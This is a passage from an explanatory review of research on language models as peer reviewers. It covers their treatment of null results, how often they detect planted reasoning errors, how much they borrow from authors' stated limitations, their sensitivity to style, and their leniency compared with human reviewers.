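A reviewer could have better defended the same choice by pointing out that the smaller study must have found an effect about a quarter larger to reach nearly the same p-value with fewer people. GPT-4 did not make that argument, and the abstracts did not report effect sizes.

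The test used a single pair of abstracts and an old model. The sample size changed along with the result, and the model had to pick a winner, so the test can't show how many points a paper reviewed alone would lose for a null result.

GPT-4 did better with another pair of abstracts, about two coffee studies that each had 1,332 participants and a p-value of 0.35. One abstract reported no evidence of an effect, and the other said the researchers had "definitely proved" there was none. GPT-4 preferred the careful abstract all three times and explained why the other conclusion didn't follow. The careful abstract also said the study was preregistered, which may have helped it. Still, GPT-4 could evidently explain that a null result doesn't prove there is no effect, even while treating 0.05 as a sharp boundary between good and bad results.

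### Do models expect experiments to succeed?

In theory, models may undervalue null results because they learn about science largely from published papers, which mostly report successes. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models wrongly learn that most experiments work, and that this may make them worse at spotting flawed research. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, makes a similar argument about AI systems that generate and test hypotheses.

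The shortage of null results is well documented. Lee cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Positive results appeared in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap, but it almost certainly explains some of it. Much of the filtering happens before peer review. Lee also cites a finding that about two-thirds of the null results from one set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation were never written up.

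Chauhan tries to quantify the distortion with a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan then calculates that an AI system could amplify the distortion 2.18 times, by multiplying three factors for the biases it might add when it retrieves papers, summarises them and evaluates the output. Some of these figures are better supported than others.

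| Figure | Status |
|---|---|
| 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports were positive | Measured |
| 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated | Measured |
| The literature presents 92% of psychology hypotheses as successful | Assumed for the example |
| Null result gap of 0.56 in psychology | Half measured, half assumed |
| Amplification of 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18 | Illustrative; Chauhan chose the three factors |

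The gap of 0.56 is a plausible rough figure, since 92% is close to the measured 96%, although a failed replication doesn't prove the original finding was false. The factor of 2.18 has much weaker support, because Chauhan bases the choice of factors loosely on other research and nobody has measured them in a working system. Multiplying the gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two shares, so Chauhan calls the product an index.

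Neither paper tests whether models expect success. Lee calls the claim about reviewers untested and proposes a related experiment in which models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from their starting information.

Even if models do expect success, it takes another step to get from there to a lower score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer can't tell careful experiments from careless ones. Half are careful and detect a real effect 80% of the time, while careless ones detect it 30% of the time. Both kinds report an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. If the reviewer is 90% sure that the effect is real, the chance of a null result is:

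careful experiment: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275

careless experiment: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.725

After seeing a null result, the reviewer should therefore put the chance that the experiment was careful at 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.725), or 27.5%. The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives:

| Belief that the effect is real | Chance the experiment was careful, after a null result | After a significant result |
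|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.6% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 41.1% | 70.8% |
| 90% | 27.5% | 72.5% |

The more a reviewer expects an effect, the more a null result looks like the fault of the experiment. Some penalty for a null result is rational, but a reviewer who has learned from a one-sided literature to expect an effect 90% of the time, when the true rate is 50%, will penalize it too much. The case for a penalty also depends on differences in quality that the reviewer can't see. When a paper describes its methods in full, the reviewer has less need to infer its quality from the result.

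Chopra and colleagues tried something similar with people, telling some of the economists what experts had predicted. When experts had expected a large effect, a null result lowered a study's estimated chance of publication by a further 6.3 percentage points, which is consistent with the calculation. But the penalty did not clearly shrink when experts had expected no effect, and the results for quality ratings were too uncertain to resolve the question.

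A recent test counts somewhat against the idea that current models tend to predict success. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug makes a gene more active in a cancer cell line, along with results from related experiments. The models estimated the probability that direct evidence supported each hypothesis. Half the hypotheses were supported, but the models' estimates were generally too low.

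This may reflect the kind of hypothesis more than a general tendency towards low estimates. Most drugs probably have no effect on most genes, so a low estimate would often be right outside a set that the researchers had balanced so that half the hypotheses were true. A model could give low estimates for drug and gene pairs taken from a database and still predict that the main hypothesis of a well-written paper will be supported.

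Igoe and colleagues also found that the models changed their estimates too much in response to new results. A model that does this when reviewing could overreact to the difference between a significant and a null result, even if it expected neither. Models may also have learned to penalize null results directly from human reviews in their training data. A result swap could establish whether the penalty exists, but finding its cause would take further experiments.

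### Separating the outcome from the wording

A test that swaps a paper's results to see how a language model's review changes would also need to control the wording. Authors with a null result have good reason to write cautiously, and hedging by itself lowers model scores. If a model prefers a confidently worded paper with a significant result to a hedged paper with a null one, it could be reacting to the result or the wording.

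A two-by-two design solves this by giving each study four versions. For the knee trial, the null versions would keep the 3-point reduction in pain, and the significant versions would report the hypothetical 8-point reduction from the opening section.

| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Null | "The trial did not appear to show an effect on pain." | "The trial clearly did not show an effect on pain." |
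| Significant | "The drug appeared to reduce pain." | "The drug clearly reduced pain." |

The next table gives invented average scores, out of 10, from three imaginary reviewers. All three score the version with a significant result and confident wording 1.2 points above the version with a null result and hedged wording, so comparing only those two versions would not distinguish the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Null, hedged | Null, confident | Significant, hedged | Significant, confident | Effect of outcome | Effect of wording |
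|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 4.6 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The effect of outcome is the average gain from changing null to significant while the wording stays the same. For reviewer A, that gain is 5.4 − 4.6 = 0.8 with hedged wording and 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.8 with confident wording. The effect of wording is the average gain from changing hedged to confident while the outcome stays the same. Reviewer A gives higher scores for both significance and confidence. Reviewer B's scores depend only on confidence, so it would score a confidently worded null result as high as a confidently worded significant one.

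Reviewer C's scores show why the averages aren't enough. Confident wording raises the score for a significant result by 0.8 points but lowers the score for a null result by 0.2. Statisticians call this difference of 1.0 an interaction. It could arise if the reviewer misread "clearly did not show an effect" as a claim to have proved that the drug does nothing. With this reviewer, advice to write more confidently would help only papers that report significant results.

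Such an experiment would need a fair number of studies. If *s* is again the standard deviation of a model's repeated scores for one text, the standard error with *n* studies is *s* / √*n* for the outcome and wording effects and 2*s* / √*n* for their interaction. With 100 studies and the variation that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured, the standard error of the outcome effect would be about 0.05 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the interaction, it would be about 0.10 and 0.25, respectively.

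The versions should also contain equally detailed numbers. Al-Amodi (2026), in *Surface or Substance?*, took the numbers out of 36 conference abstracts, and the scores GPT-4o-mini gave them fell by about 2 points out of 100. If the significant version gave an exact effect and the null version said only that there was "no difference", part of the gap in scores might come from the missing figures.

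The studies should be invented or unpublished, because a model might otherwise remember how a real trial turned out. A fifth version without results, like Mahoney's, would help show whether the model raises scores for significant results or lowers them for null ones. Each version should include the same planted errors, as in the orthopaedic experiment, since a reviewer should find the same mistakes whether or not the drug worked.

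## Do model reviewers accept conclusions the evidence does not support?

The experiments on wording tested whether reviewers change their verdicts when they shouldn't. A reviewer that gave every paper a 6 would pass those tests. The opposite test is to edit a paper so that its conclusions no longer follow from its evidence, and see whether the review gets more critical.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) planted faulty reasoning in 133 papers and found no significant reaction from any of 12 reviewing systems. Newer models are better at finding planted errors, but most still miss a large share.

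### Breaking one link in the argument

Dycke and Gurevych treat a paper as a chain in which a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support the findings presented as the paper's contribution. The paper is sound only if every link holds. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reviewer can check the later links using the paper alone, and so should catch any error in them.

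All the papers had been accepted at recent AI and language-technology conferences. To extract each paper's chain, GPT-4o-mini summarised the research goal, listed the claimed contributions, kept the ones that rested on data and ranked them by relevance to the goal. It then collected the conclusions and results and linked each to the claim it supported. Three researchers checked 139 of the extracted pieces and judged 77% of them factually accurate. That isn't a high rate, but the mistakes matter only if they carry through to the edited papers, which the researchers also checked.

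GPT-4o-mini then broke one link at a time, starting with the highest-ranked finding, and changed the text, tables and captions to match. The examples below are shortened from the dataset.

| Part edited | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A speech model beats text-only models and earlier speech models. | It beats all existing models. |
| Conclusion | A training method raises accuracy on a maths test by 5%. | It raises accuracy by 5%, and by 7% in a further result that the experiments never produced. |
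| Result | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907. | The score is 0.807, but the conclusion drawn from it stays the same. |

Other edits to findings presented a correlation as a cause, reversed cause and effect, or deleted a condition that limited the claim, so many of the edits are overclaims.

Almost any edit can change what a model writes, so the researchers also made about four harmless versions of each paper. These switched between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. There were 391 broken versions and 540 harmless ones. For each version, the researchers compared the system's review with its review of the original on three measures: the number of soundness-related topics discussed, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. A system that detects broken logic should be more critical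 of the broken versions than of the harmless ones.

Comparing a reviewer's scores for a sound paper and a broken version of it gives better evidence of uncritical reading than a high score would. Suppose one reviewer gives the sound paper an 8 and the broken version a 6, while another gives both a 5. Only the first reviewer's score depended on the argument, even though the second looks stricter. A high score can come from a generous scale or a good paper, but neither explains why a score would stay the same after the argument was broken.

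### No measurable reaction

Nine of the 12 systems used one of five general models with a review prompt. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Microsoft's Phi-4, and most were tested both with and without the conference's reviewing guidelines. Of the other three systems, TreeReviewer divides the work among several model calls, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer are models trained on peer reviews.

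After correction for the number of tests, no system reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. Even before correction, only two of the 36 p-values fell below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

The researchers measured each system's reaction by taking the difference between the average effects of edits that broke the logic and harmless edits, then dividing it by the standard deviation of the harmless edits' effects. Averaged over the three measures, the result ranged from 0.018 for DeepSeek V3 with the generic prompt to 0.126 for Reviewer2. Even in Reviewer2, the most responsive system, breaking the logic moved the reviews by only about an eighth of that standard deviation.

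The researchers built an artificial reviewer to check that the method could detect a reaction. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. Its reaction was 1.702 and was significant on all three measures.

This check is easier to pass than it looks, because the artificial reviewer's reviews were otherwise stable. The statements in its reviews of the original and harmless versions had an overlap of 0.96, where 1 means identical content. For the real systems, the overlap was between 0.27 and 0.57. An extra comment is much easier to notice in a stable review than in one where half the content changes because of a few spelling edits.

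With 391 broken and 540 harmless versions, the difference between their averages has a standard error of roughly 0.07 standard deviations, so the test would usually miss a real difference of 0.1 standard deviations. For example, if the number of soundness topics has a standard deviation of 2 across versions, and a system raises one extra topic, the planted flaw, in a fifth of its reviews of broken versions, their average rises by 0.2 topics, or 0.1 standard deviations. That increase would probably not be significant, even though the system caught 20% of the flaws.

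Later results from the same benchmark are very similar. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested a reviewing agent that logs which claims it has checked. Its reviews identified 27% of the planted errors, compared with 21% for the strongest of the other systems. These figures don't show what the 2025 systems caught, but they are a good reason not to read "no significant effect" as meaning that model reviewers never notice the errors.

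Score increases and decreases may also have cancelled out. Some of the edits make a paper look more impressive, and Li and colleagues found that bolder claims about novelty and scope raise scores. If a system raised scores for the imaginary 7% improvement in some papers and lowered them for the flaw in others, the average change could stay near zero. The main comparison pools all the broken versions, so it can't show whether this happened. Cancellation would not be reassuring, because raising a score for an unsupported claim is worse than ignoring the claim.

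### Were the edits really errors?

The same three researchers judged 92 of the broken versions, drawn from 10 papers. They found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% changed no more than necessary.

But they often disagreed about individual cases. Their agreement on whether an edit damaged soundness was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed on 40% of the edited conclusions and 33% of the edited findings. Some edits were ambiguous, such as inserting "significant", which can mean "statistically significant" or just "large". The percentages are imprecise because only about 25 versions went to more than one person in the main check.

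Ambiguous edits can't explain most of the result, although a model that ignores an edit hasn't clearly failed if experts can't agree that the edit is an error. Even if 40% of all the edits were harmless, a larger share than the researchers' judgments suggest, a reviewer that responded to the other 60% as strongly as the artificial reviewer did would still show a reaction of about 1.0. That is eight times the largest value for any real system.

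Dycke and Gurevych did not ask people to review the broken papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether human reviewers would have done better. In the orthopaedic experiment described earlier, human reviewers found on average fewer than one of five planted errors.

### Asking only for errors

A model might notice a flaw but leave it out of a review because the review has to cover many subjects. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) removed this possibility by asking models only to find errors. Its benchmark contains 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one planted error that undermines a central claim. Some papers appear twice, with a different error each time.

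To build the dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed the main claims of papers accepted at ICML 2025 and rewrote passages to introduce a conceptual mistake that would invalidate one of those claims. The model that had planted an error then judged whether it was too easy and tried to find it in the altered paper. The researchers discarded errors that the model judged too easy or found. People checked 118 planted errors and judged 110 of them valid.

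Each of five models then read the finished papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first. The table shows how often these lists included the planted error.

| Model | First passage | First three | First ten | Median number of passages listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
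| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek did best when up to ten passages were counted, partly because they listed about twice as many passages as the other models. The models are much closer together when only the first three are counted. FLAWS doesn't penalize wrong guesses, although somebody would have to check them in real reviewing.

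These rates are low by design. The filtering kept only 7% of the errors that GPT-5 planted and 39% of those that Gemini planted, so GPT-5 would probably find far more than 39.1% of an unfiltered set. The benchmark still shows that a strong model from 2025 can search for an error fatal to a paper's main claim and usually miss it.

### Newer models

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They planted 357 errors in the mathematics, numbers and citations, along with "general" errors that ranged from typos to invented evidence and abstracts that contradicted the paper. Each model reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

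| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.5 found more than 60% of the errors without any hint that they were there. It did slightly better in the general category, which is closest to the broken arguments that Dycke and Gurevych tested, finding about two-thirds of the errors in both fields. When it reviewed clean copies with the short prompt, fewer than one in ten of its objections were clearly false, so it wasn't simply objecting to everything.

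These numbers don't measure progress since FLAWS, because the errors were much easier to find. Some were blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100%, and nobody removed the ones that models could already find. Zubeldia and colleagues also counted whether a review mentioned the error, not whether its verdict changed, so a reviewer could get credit for pointing out that the abstract contradicts the results and still recommend acceptance.

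Models differ widely in how many errors they find. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found more than five times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenReviewer, a small open model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found fewer than 2% of the errors in either field. Learning to write like a reviewer evidently doesn't teach a model to check a paper, although OpenReviewer's small size may also explain its poor result.

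Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar spread in psychology. Out of 100 errors planted in ten papers, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so models can detect many of the errors that individual systems missed. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the problem with spun abstracts, which often mislead by leaving out the primary result. Such an omission may be harder to catch than an unsupported claim because it gives the reviewer no sentence to question.

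### Repeating the authors' own limitations

A reviewer that lists many weaknesses can still be uncritical if it takes them from the authors. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, collected 500 papers that stated their own limitations and compared those statements with reviews by people and by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's reviews matched the stated limitations 4.5 times as closely as the human reviews did. Reviews by three open-weight models also matched them more closely than the human reviews did.

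One of the papers was about NEFTune, a way of improving chatbots by adding noise during training. The authors acknowledged that they had relied on one main evaluation, had not tested larger models on several datasets, had mostly kept the training settings fixed and did not fully understand why the method worked. GPT-4o's list of weaknesses covered the same four points.

*Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) describes a related pattern in five models' reviews of 1,683 papers. The models reproduced descriptive and approving content well, but were poor at identifying weaknesses and at adjusting their criticism to each paper's quality.

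Ye and colleagues found that model reviews overlapped with the limitations authors disclosed. They warn that authors could exploit this by disclosing a minor weakness they already know how to fix, so that they have a reply ready if the reviewer repeats it. The comparison doesn't show that this would work. The researchers did not add or remove any limitations, so they could not tell whether the disclosures displaced other criticism.

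The ratio of 4.5 also depends on the human reviewers, who have little reason to repeat a weakness that the authors have already admitted. Their low overlap with the limitations section therefore isn't necessarily a sign of deeper reading. GPT-4o was prompted to give possible reasons to reject the paper, and a limitations section is an obvious place to find some.

Repeating a stated limitation can be deference or correct reading, depending on how the reviewer uses it, but both count as overlap. Suppose the knee trial's stated limitation is that six secondary outcomes were measured without adjusting for their number. A reviewer who repeats this and concludes that the sleep result is weak has read the paper well. If the only stated limitation is instead that the trial was short, a reviewer who repeats it and overlooks the null result for pain has let the paper determine the criticism.

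A better test would delete the limitations section, or replace it with a trivial one, and see which criticisms the model still makes. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, did something similar for another purpose, removing the stated limitations from conference papers and asking models to write their own. GPT-4o mini's lists covered 49% of the points that the papers' authors and human reviewers had raised, and the smaller Llama 3 8B's covered 62%. So the models could produce many of these criticisms without copying them. But the measure doesn't penalise long lists of generic complaints, which may be why the weaker model scored higher, and it doesn't separate the authors' points from the reviewers'.

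Al Azher and colleagues also state that models usually repeat the limitations authors report, but they did not measure how often. The 4.5 ratio describes models from 2024. It appears that no one has tested it since, so it may not hold for current models.

How authors respond to a known weakness may also matter. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that AI reviewers can mistake appearing to address a limitation for resolving it.

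### Trust, reasoning or attention

A model may miss an error because it defers to the authors, fails to recognise that the conclusion doesn't follow, or doesn't compare the passages that conflict. Dycke and Gurevych blame weak reasoning, but acknowledge that future work needs to distinguish failing to find the relevant information from failing to recognise a fallacy. In their experiment, some systems may not have received the relevant passage, because the researchers truncated papers that were too long for a model to handle well.

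Trust in the authors can't easily explain the results from FLAWS, because the models' only task there was to look for errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested trust more directly with two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models reviewed conference papers containing 145 planted errors, some of which were claims strengthened beyond what the results supported. They found 12.1% of the errors overall, and the rate did not differ significantly whether the authors were anonymous, from famous universities or from obscure ones. The models therefore don't seem to check authors from famous universities less carefully, but they may still believe whatever a paper states, no matter who wrote it, which could be a form of sycophancy.

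Limited attention fits several of the results better than trust does. When Alharbi told the models to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures, they found 22.2% of the errors. The instruction gave them no new reasoning ability, so they probably missed some errors earlier because they didn't check. But it may also have made them more suspicious, so trust could still explain some of the misses.

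Pixtral caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as describing an improvement as significant and then giving p = 0.08. A reader can spot that within a single sentence. Without the extra instruction, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls as a model gets deeper, in a paper whose tables show it rising. The reasoning is trivial, but the reviewer has to connect two distant parts of the paper.

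Zubeldia and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, an agent that can open files and run programs. With the short prompt, it read each astrophysics paper without running any calculations and found 28.8% of the errors. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts and found 61.0%. The model and its tools were the same both times, so many of the errors it missed with the short prompt were ones it was able to find.

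A miss can also be partly due to chance. An error that GPT-5 planted stayed in the FLAWS benchmark only if GPT-5 then failed to find it, yet GPT-5 found 30.9% of these errors in the main test. The main test's more lenient definition of success explains some of these detections, but a model may well find an error on a second reading that it missed on the first.

Weak reasoning is probably still part of the cause. The long prompt did not bring Gemini 3.1 Pro up to GPT-5.5's level. Dycke and Gurevych also argue that models do better when they can recall the right answer, as when a paper misstates a well-known formula. Models usually can't do this for a new paper's central claim.

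An experiment could separate the three causes by starting from errors that a reviewer missed. Researchers would first show the model only the conflicting passages and ask whether the conclusion follows. If the model misses the problem again, its reasoning is at fault. If it finds the problem, they would give it the whole paper again and ask it to restate both passages before writing a review, without suggesting that anything is wrong. If the model now reports the conflict, it probably had not compared the passages the first time. If it restates both correctly and still accepts the conclusion, it is more likely to be trusting the text.

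## What records of real reviewing show

The experiments described so far altered papers or abstracts and compared the reviews. Other researchers have left papers unaltered and looked for patterns in the scores. They can study far more papers this way, but causes are hard to identify because better papers may also be better written, authors choose whether to use a language model, and reviewers who use one may differ from those who don't.

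### Complex abstracts and ChatGPT scores

In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 99,277 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of research quality. Three ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract, and the researchers averaged the scores. They compared these averages with each abstract's Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which rises with longer sentences and words. ChatGPT gave significantly higher scores to more complex abstracts in 23 of 34 subject areas. Expert scores rose with complexity in nine areas and fell in six.

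The expert scores are a weak point because the REF destroyed its scores for individual articles, so the researchers gave each article its department's average. That hides differences between articles and tends to shrink any correlation, as the researchers acknowledge in the journal version, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026). A fairer comparison uses Thelwall's individual scores for 500 articles from each of six areas. The table gives the correlation between grade level and score.

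| Area | ChatGPT | Thelwall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 |
| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 |
| Biological sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 |

ChatGPT's correlation is higher than the expert's in all six areas, but the expert, Thelwall, is one information scientist working mostly outside his own field. One person's scores are also noisier than an average of many ChatGPT scores, and noise weakens correlations. Noise alone could explain the gap in clinical medicine only if lasting differences between articles accounted for at most (0.124 / 0.329)², or 14%, of the variation in Thelwall's scores. That seems too low, so noise is probably only part of the explanation.

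Complex wording can also be a reasonable clue to quality. The phrase "randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled" raises an abstract's reading grade level, and it also describes a strong trial design. ChatGPT had only the abstract, so it had more reason to rely on such clues than REF assessors, who could read the article.

In a controlled test, Li and colleagues made the language of machine-learning papers more elaborate or simpler, and average scores barely changed. This is evidence against complex language itself raising scores. ChatGPT's scores may instead rise with something that tends to accompany complex language, such as technical methods. But the two studies used different models and fields, and one used abstracts while the other used full papers, so both results could be right.

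ChatGPT gave longer abstracts higher scores in 22 areas and lower scores in seven, which suggests that it doesn't simply prefer longer abstracts. The correlation between length and score was 0.218 in history and −0.311 in clinical medicine, where many journals impose word limits and fixed headings.

### Reviewers who use models

At real conferences, a person usually decides the score, even when a model helps with the review. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a text detector to find AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and compared them with other reviews of the same papers. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. In a separate comparison of similar papers, those with one AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those with none. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9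 percentage points.

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. A reviewer short of time might be more likely both to use a model and to give a safe, generous score.

Kim and colleagues avoided that problem at ICML 2026 by randomly assigning some willing reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Across 940 papers that had reviewers of both kinds, scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Acceptance rates were also nearly identical in a related comparison that randomised papers.

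This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the policies changed behaviour only modestly. A detector classified 48.2% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of about 13 percentage points. The ICLR gap of 0.14 is equivalent to about 0.08 on ICML's scale. If model use had that effect, the policies would have moved the average score by only about 0.01 points, well inside the interval. Both policies also prohibited reviewers from asking a model to judge the paper, so the experiment provides little evidence about models' own judgments.

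Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) asked in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* whether AI-assisted reviews especially favor AI-assisted papers. At first they seemed to, because AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

Most of that extra kindness seems to come from leniency towards weak papers, which were more often AI-assisted. Suppose reviewers who use models add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 80% of AI-assisted papers are weak, compared with 40% of the others, the AI-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the others gain 0.2, even though the reviewers treat equally good papers alike.

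The data mostly fit this account. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the extra kindness fell from 0.38 points to 0.10 (p = 0.058), and they found no significant favouritism among accepted papers. The same comparison within separate quality bands found none either, but each band had only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a moderate preference. A regression across different papers did find significant extra kindness, about 0.5 points, towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality, though some of that may reflect other differences between the papers.

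### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference at which models wrote and reviewed papers. They took 100 real ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same topics. The model reviewer gave the model-written papers an average score of 6.21 and the human-written ones 5.94. With an acceptance threshold of 6, it accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

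In the 15 pairs where the model reviewer scored the model-written paper furthest above the human-written one, human judges preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the model-written one 33.3%. These pairs probably exaggerate how much human judges and the model reviewer usually disagree, because choosing the largest gaps also selects cases where the model reviewer made its largest errors.

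The writing models had also predicted their results instead of running the experiments. Invented results can look better than real ones, so the reviewer may have been rewarding the results more than the style.

The model-written papers were shorter than the human ones, used longer words and had a more varied vocabulary. Their shorter length may explain part of the difference in variety, because the researchers measured variety as the share of distinct words and phrases, which tends to be higher in shorter texts.

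Better evidence on style comes from a test in which a model polished human papers while trying to preserve their content. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model polished 40% of the text, consistent with the gains from rewriting that Baumann and colleagues found. These papers started below the average for all the human papers, so some of the gain could be regression to the mean. But regression alone wouldn't explain why scores rose as the model polished more of the text.

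*LLM-REVal* also reports that human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts had more negative keywords. These papers often concerned bias, risk, adversarial attacks or limitations. Scores for model-written papers rose with the number of negative keywords. The researchers suggest that framing explains the difference, because the model-written abstracts stayed positive even when they covered negative subjects.

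That would fit the penalty for caution in the controlled experiments, but the simulation can't confirm it. Papers about fairness or risk may also use different methods or have fewer performance gains to report, and nobody tested the same abstract rewritten in a more positive tone. The researchers also point to a few human papers that the model reviewer kept rejecting through five rounds of revision. Human reviewers at ICLR had given those papers only about 5 out of 10, and one was accepted, so they are weak evidence that the model undervalued good work.

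### How lenient are the models?

Many models score papers higher than people do, but the gap varies widely. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers from the same two conferences. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three newer models on 300 ICLR papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) gives average scores for three more models. All four studies used scales that run up to 10.

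| Reviewer | Papers | Compared with human scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 | Mean 1.16 higher | Zhu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | NeurIPS 2022 | Mean 2.43 higher | *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* |
| GPT-5.4 | ICLR 2025 | Mean 0.54 lower | *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* |
| GPT-5 | ICLR 2026 | Mean 2.5 higher | *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* |
| Llama and Qwen | ICLR 2026 | Mean 3.6 higher | *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* |
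| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rejected papers, ICLR 2026 | Median 2 higher | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejected papers, ICLR 2026 | Same median | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez |

Acceptance rates also vary between models. In *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts. Human reviewers had accepted about 67% of them. GPT-5 and o3 came close to that rate, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each accepted more than 98%.

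A model can match the human acceptance rate and still accept the wrong papers. A reviewer that accepted a random 67% of these manuscripts would agree with the human decisions about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²), and one that accepted everything would agree 67% of the time. Verma and Landrum report very poor accuracy for all six models, including the two with realistic acceptance rates.

Leniency also depends on the task. GPT-5's acceptance rate was close to the human rate in that test, yet it gave ICLR 2026 papers far higher scores than human reviewers did. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o, reviewing ICLR 2025 papers on its own, scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did. But when it read the human reviews and made the final recommendation, it accepted only 19.1% of papers, while the actual acceptance rate was 46.5%.

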